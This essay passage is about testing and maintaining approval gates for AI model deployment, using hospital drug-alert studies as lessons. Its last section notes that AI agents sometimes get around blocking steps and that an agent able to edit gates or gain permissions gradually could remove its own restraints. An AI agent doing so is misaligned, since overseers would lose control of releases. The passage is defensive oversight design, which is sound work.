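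Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, used this test on a commercial product that supplies the rules for such warnings. With every alert switched on, the product scored 94%, but the 358 hospitals that used it averaged 61% in 2017 and 69% in 2019. In 2018 the product caught every potentially fatal order in the test, while the hospitals caught an average of 81%.

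Hospitals may have had good reasons to switch some alerts off, since the test doesn't penalize false alarms. Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells the product. Even so, the large differences between hospitals with the same product are a good reason to test a gate as installed. An AI developer that copies another company's gate could easily end up with a much weaker one.

To test the gate, a developer could submit small, harmless models that it should block: one with no evaluation result, one with an expired manifest, and one approved by its own builder. If the gate passed any of them, nothing dangerous would go live. A weekly test would reveal such a fault within days rather than after 850 days. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the rule's author test it in the live system after every relevant change.

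The company can test approvers the same way, by planting a few bad changes among the override requests. If approvers pass four out of five of the planted changes, the company knows that they have stopped reading the requests.

### What to count, and what to retire

Counting alerts can reveal some failures. At one hospital, an outside service that checked orders for medical scans stopped sending results for four days. Nobody complained, but monitoring software detected that alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 a day to zero. Counting would also work for a gate on code changes, but a gate on major releases may go months without blocking anything, so planted faults are more useful there.

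The gate's records don't include work that never reached it. The company needs a separate list of everything in use, such as the hashes of all models running on its computers, to compare with the gate's approvals. If 40 models are running and the gate approved 37, someone needs to investigate the other three.

The company should also track how often people override each rule and why. At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that staff had overridden one alert about unchecked medication lists 99% of the time, almost 300,000 times in six months. The alert often appeared because a doctor had opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Showing the alert later might solve this, whereas deleting it would have removed a useful check.

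Written reasons for overrides can help reveal faults in a gate, even if they don't make people more careful. At another hospital, staff kept overriding a suggestion to give insulin with comments such as "Patient already received insulin". These comments led investigators to an error in the alert's logic.

Someone has to examine a random sample of blocks to find the false-block rate, since the override rate alone doesn't show it. A company should retire a check if most of its blocks are false and nobody can improve it, or if another check reliably catches the same faults. The company shouldn't retire a check merely because it has never caught anything. A check for a rare disaster may go years without a real case, so the company should judge it by whether it catches planted faults.

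Someone needs to be responsible for this upkeep and have time to do it. A member of the technical staff at the Boston hospital told Khan and Schnipper that they had "probably slacked a bit" in reviewing alerts after launch. The researchers cite a study that put the annual cost of maintaining drug alerts at 10% to 20% of the cost of creating them.

The owner needs a deputy too. One organisation relied on a single employee to switch on its flu vaccination alert each year. In two separate years that person was on leave, and the alert never came on.

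Reorganisations can have the same effect. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, a company should record who owns each gate and name a successor in any reorganisation plan.

### AI agents that write and ship code

AI agents now do some of the work that passes through these gates. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) reports that platforms such as GitHub and GitLab offer agents that monitor a pipeline, write fixes and submit them for human approval.

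A May 2026 review covers research prototypes and commercial systems in which AI agents work inside software pipelines. It distinguishes ordinary tasks, such as fixing code and rerunning tests, from changes to the pipeline itself, such as changes to its approval gates and deployment rules. None of the systems reviewed let an agent change the pipeline itself without human approval.

Barnes and colleagues also found that these systems relied for safety mainly on controls outside the agent, namely permissions, human approvals and gates. None had formal proof that its agent would behave safely, or safety limits that worked independently of those controls. The review wasn't systematic and relied partly on vendors' own descriptions, so AI companies' private systems may differ. But if the finding applies to them, an agent that could edit the gates could remove most of its own restraints.

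AI agents sometimes get around steps meant to block them, so an agent shouldn't be able to change a gate's rules, approve an override, or use the keys that sign evaluation results. It can propose a better rule or write new planted faults, as long as a person who isn't waiting for the release approves any change to the gate.

An agent could also gain this power gradually. Barnes and colleagues describe how a company might first let an agent fix code, then edit the pipeline's steps, and later adjust its deployment limits. Each extension might seem reasonable, so the gate's owner should regularly review all the agent's permissions together.

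Human approval also becomes harder as agents produce more code. If they increased the number of changes tenfold and the gate blocked the same share, the 200 blocks in the earlier example would become 2,000. Examining them all properly would take 1,000 hours a month, or about six full-time reviewers. A company with only one reviewer would still require human approval, but that person could properly examine fewer than one block in six.
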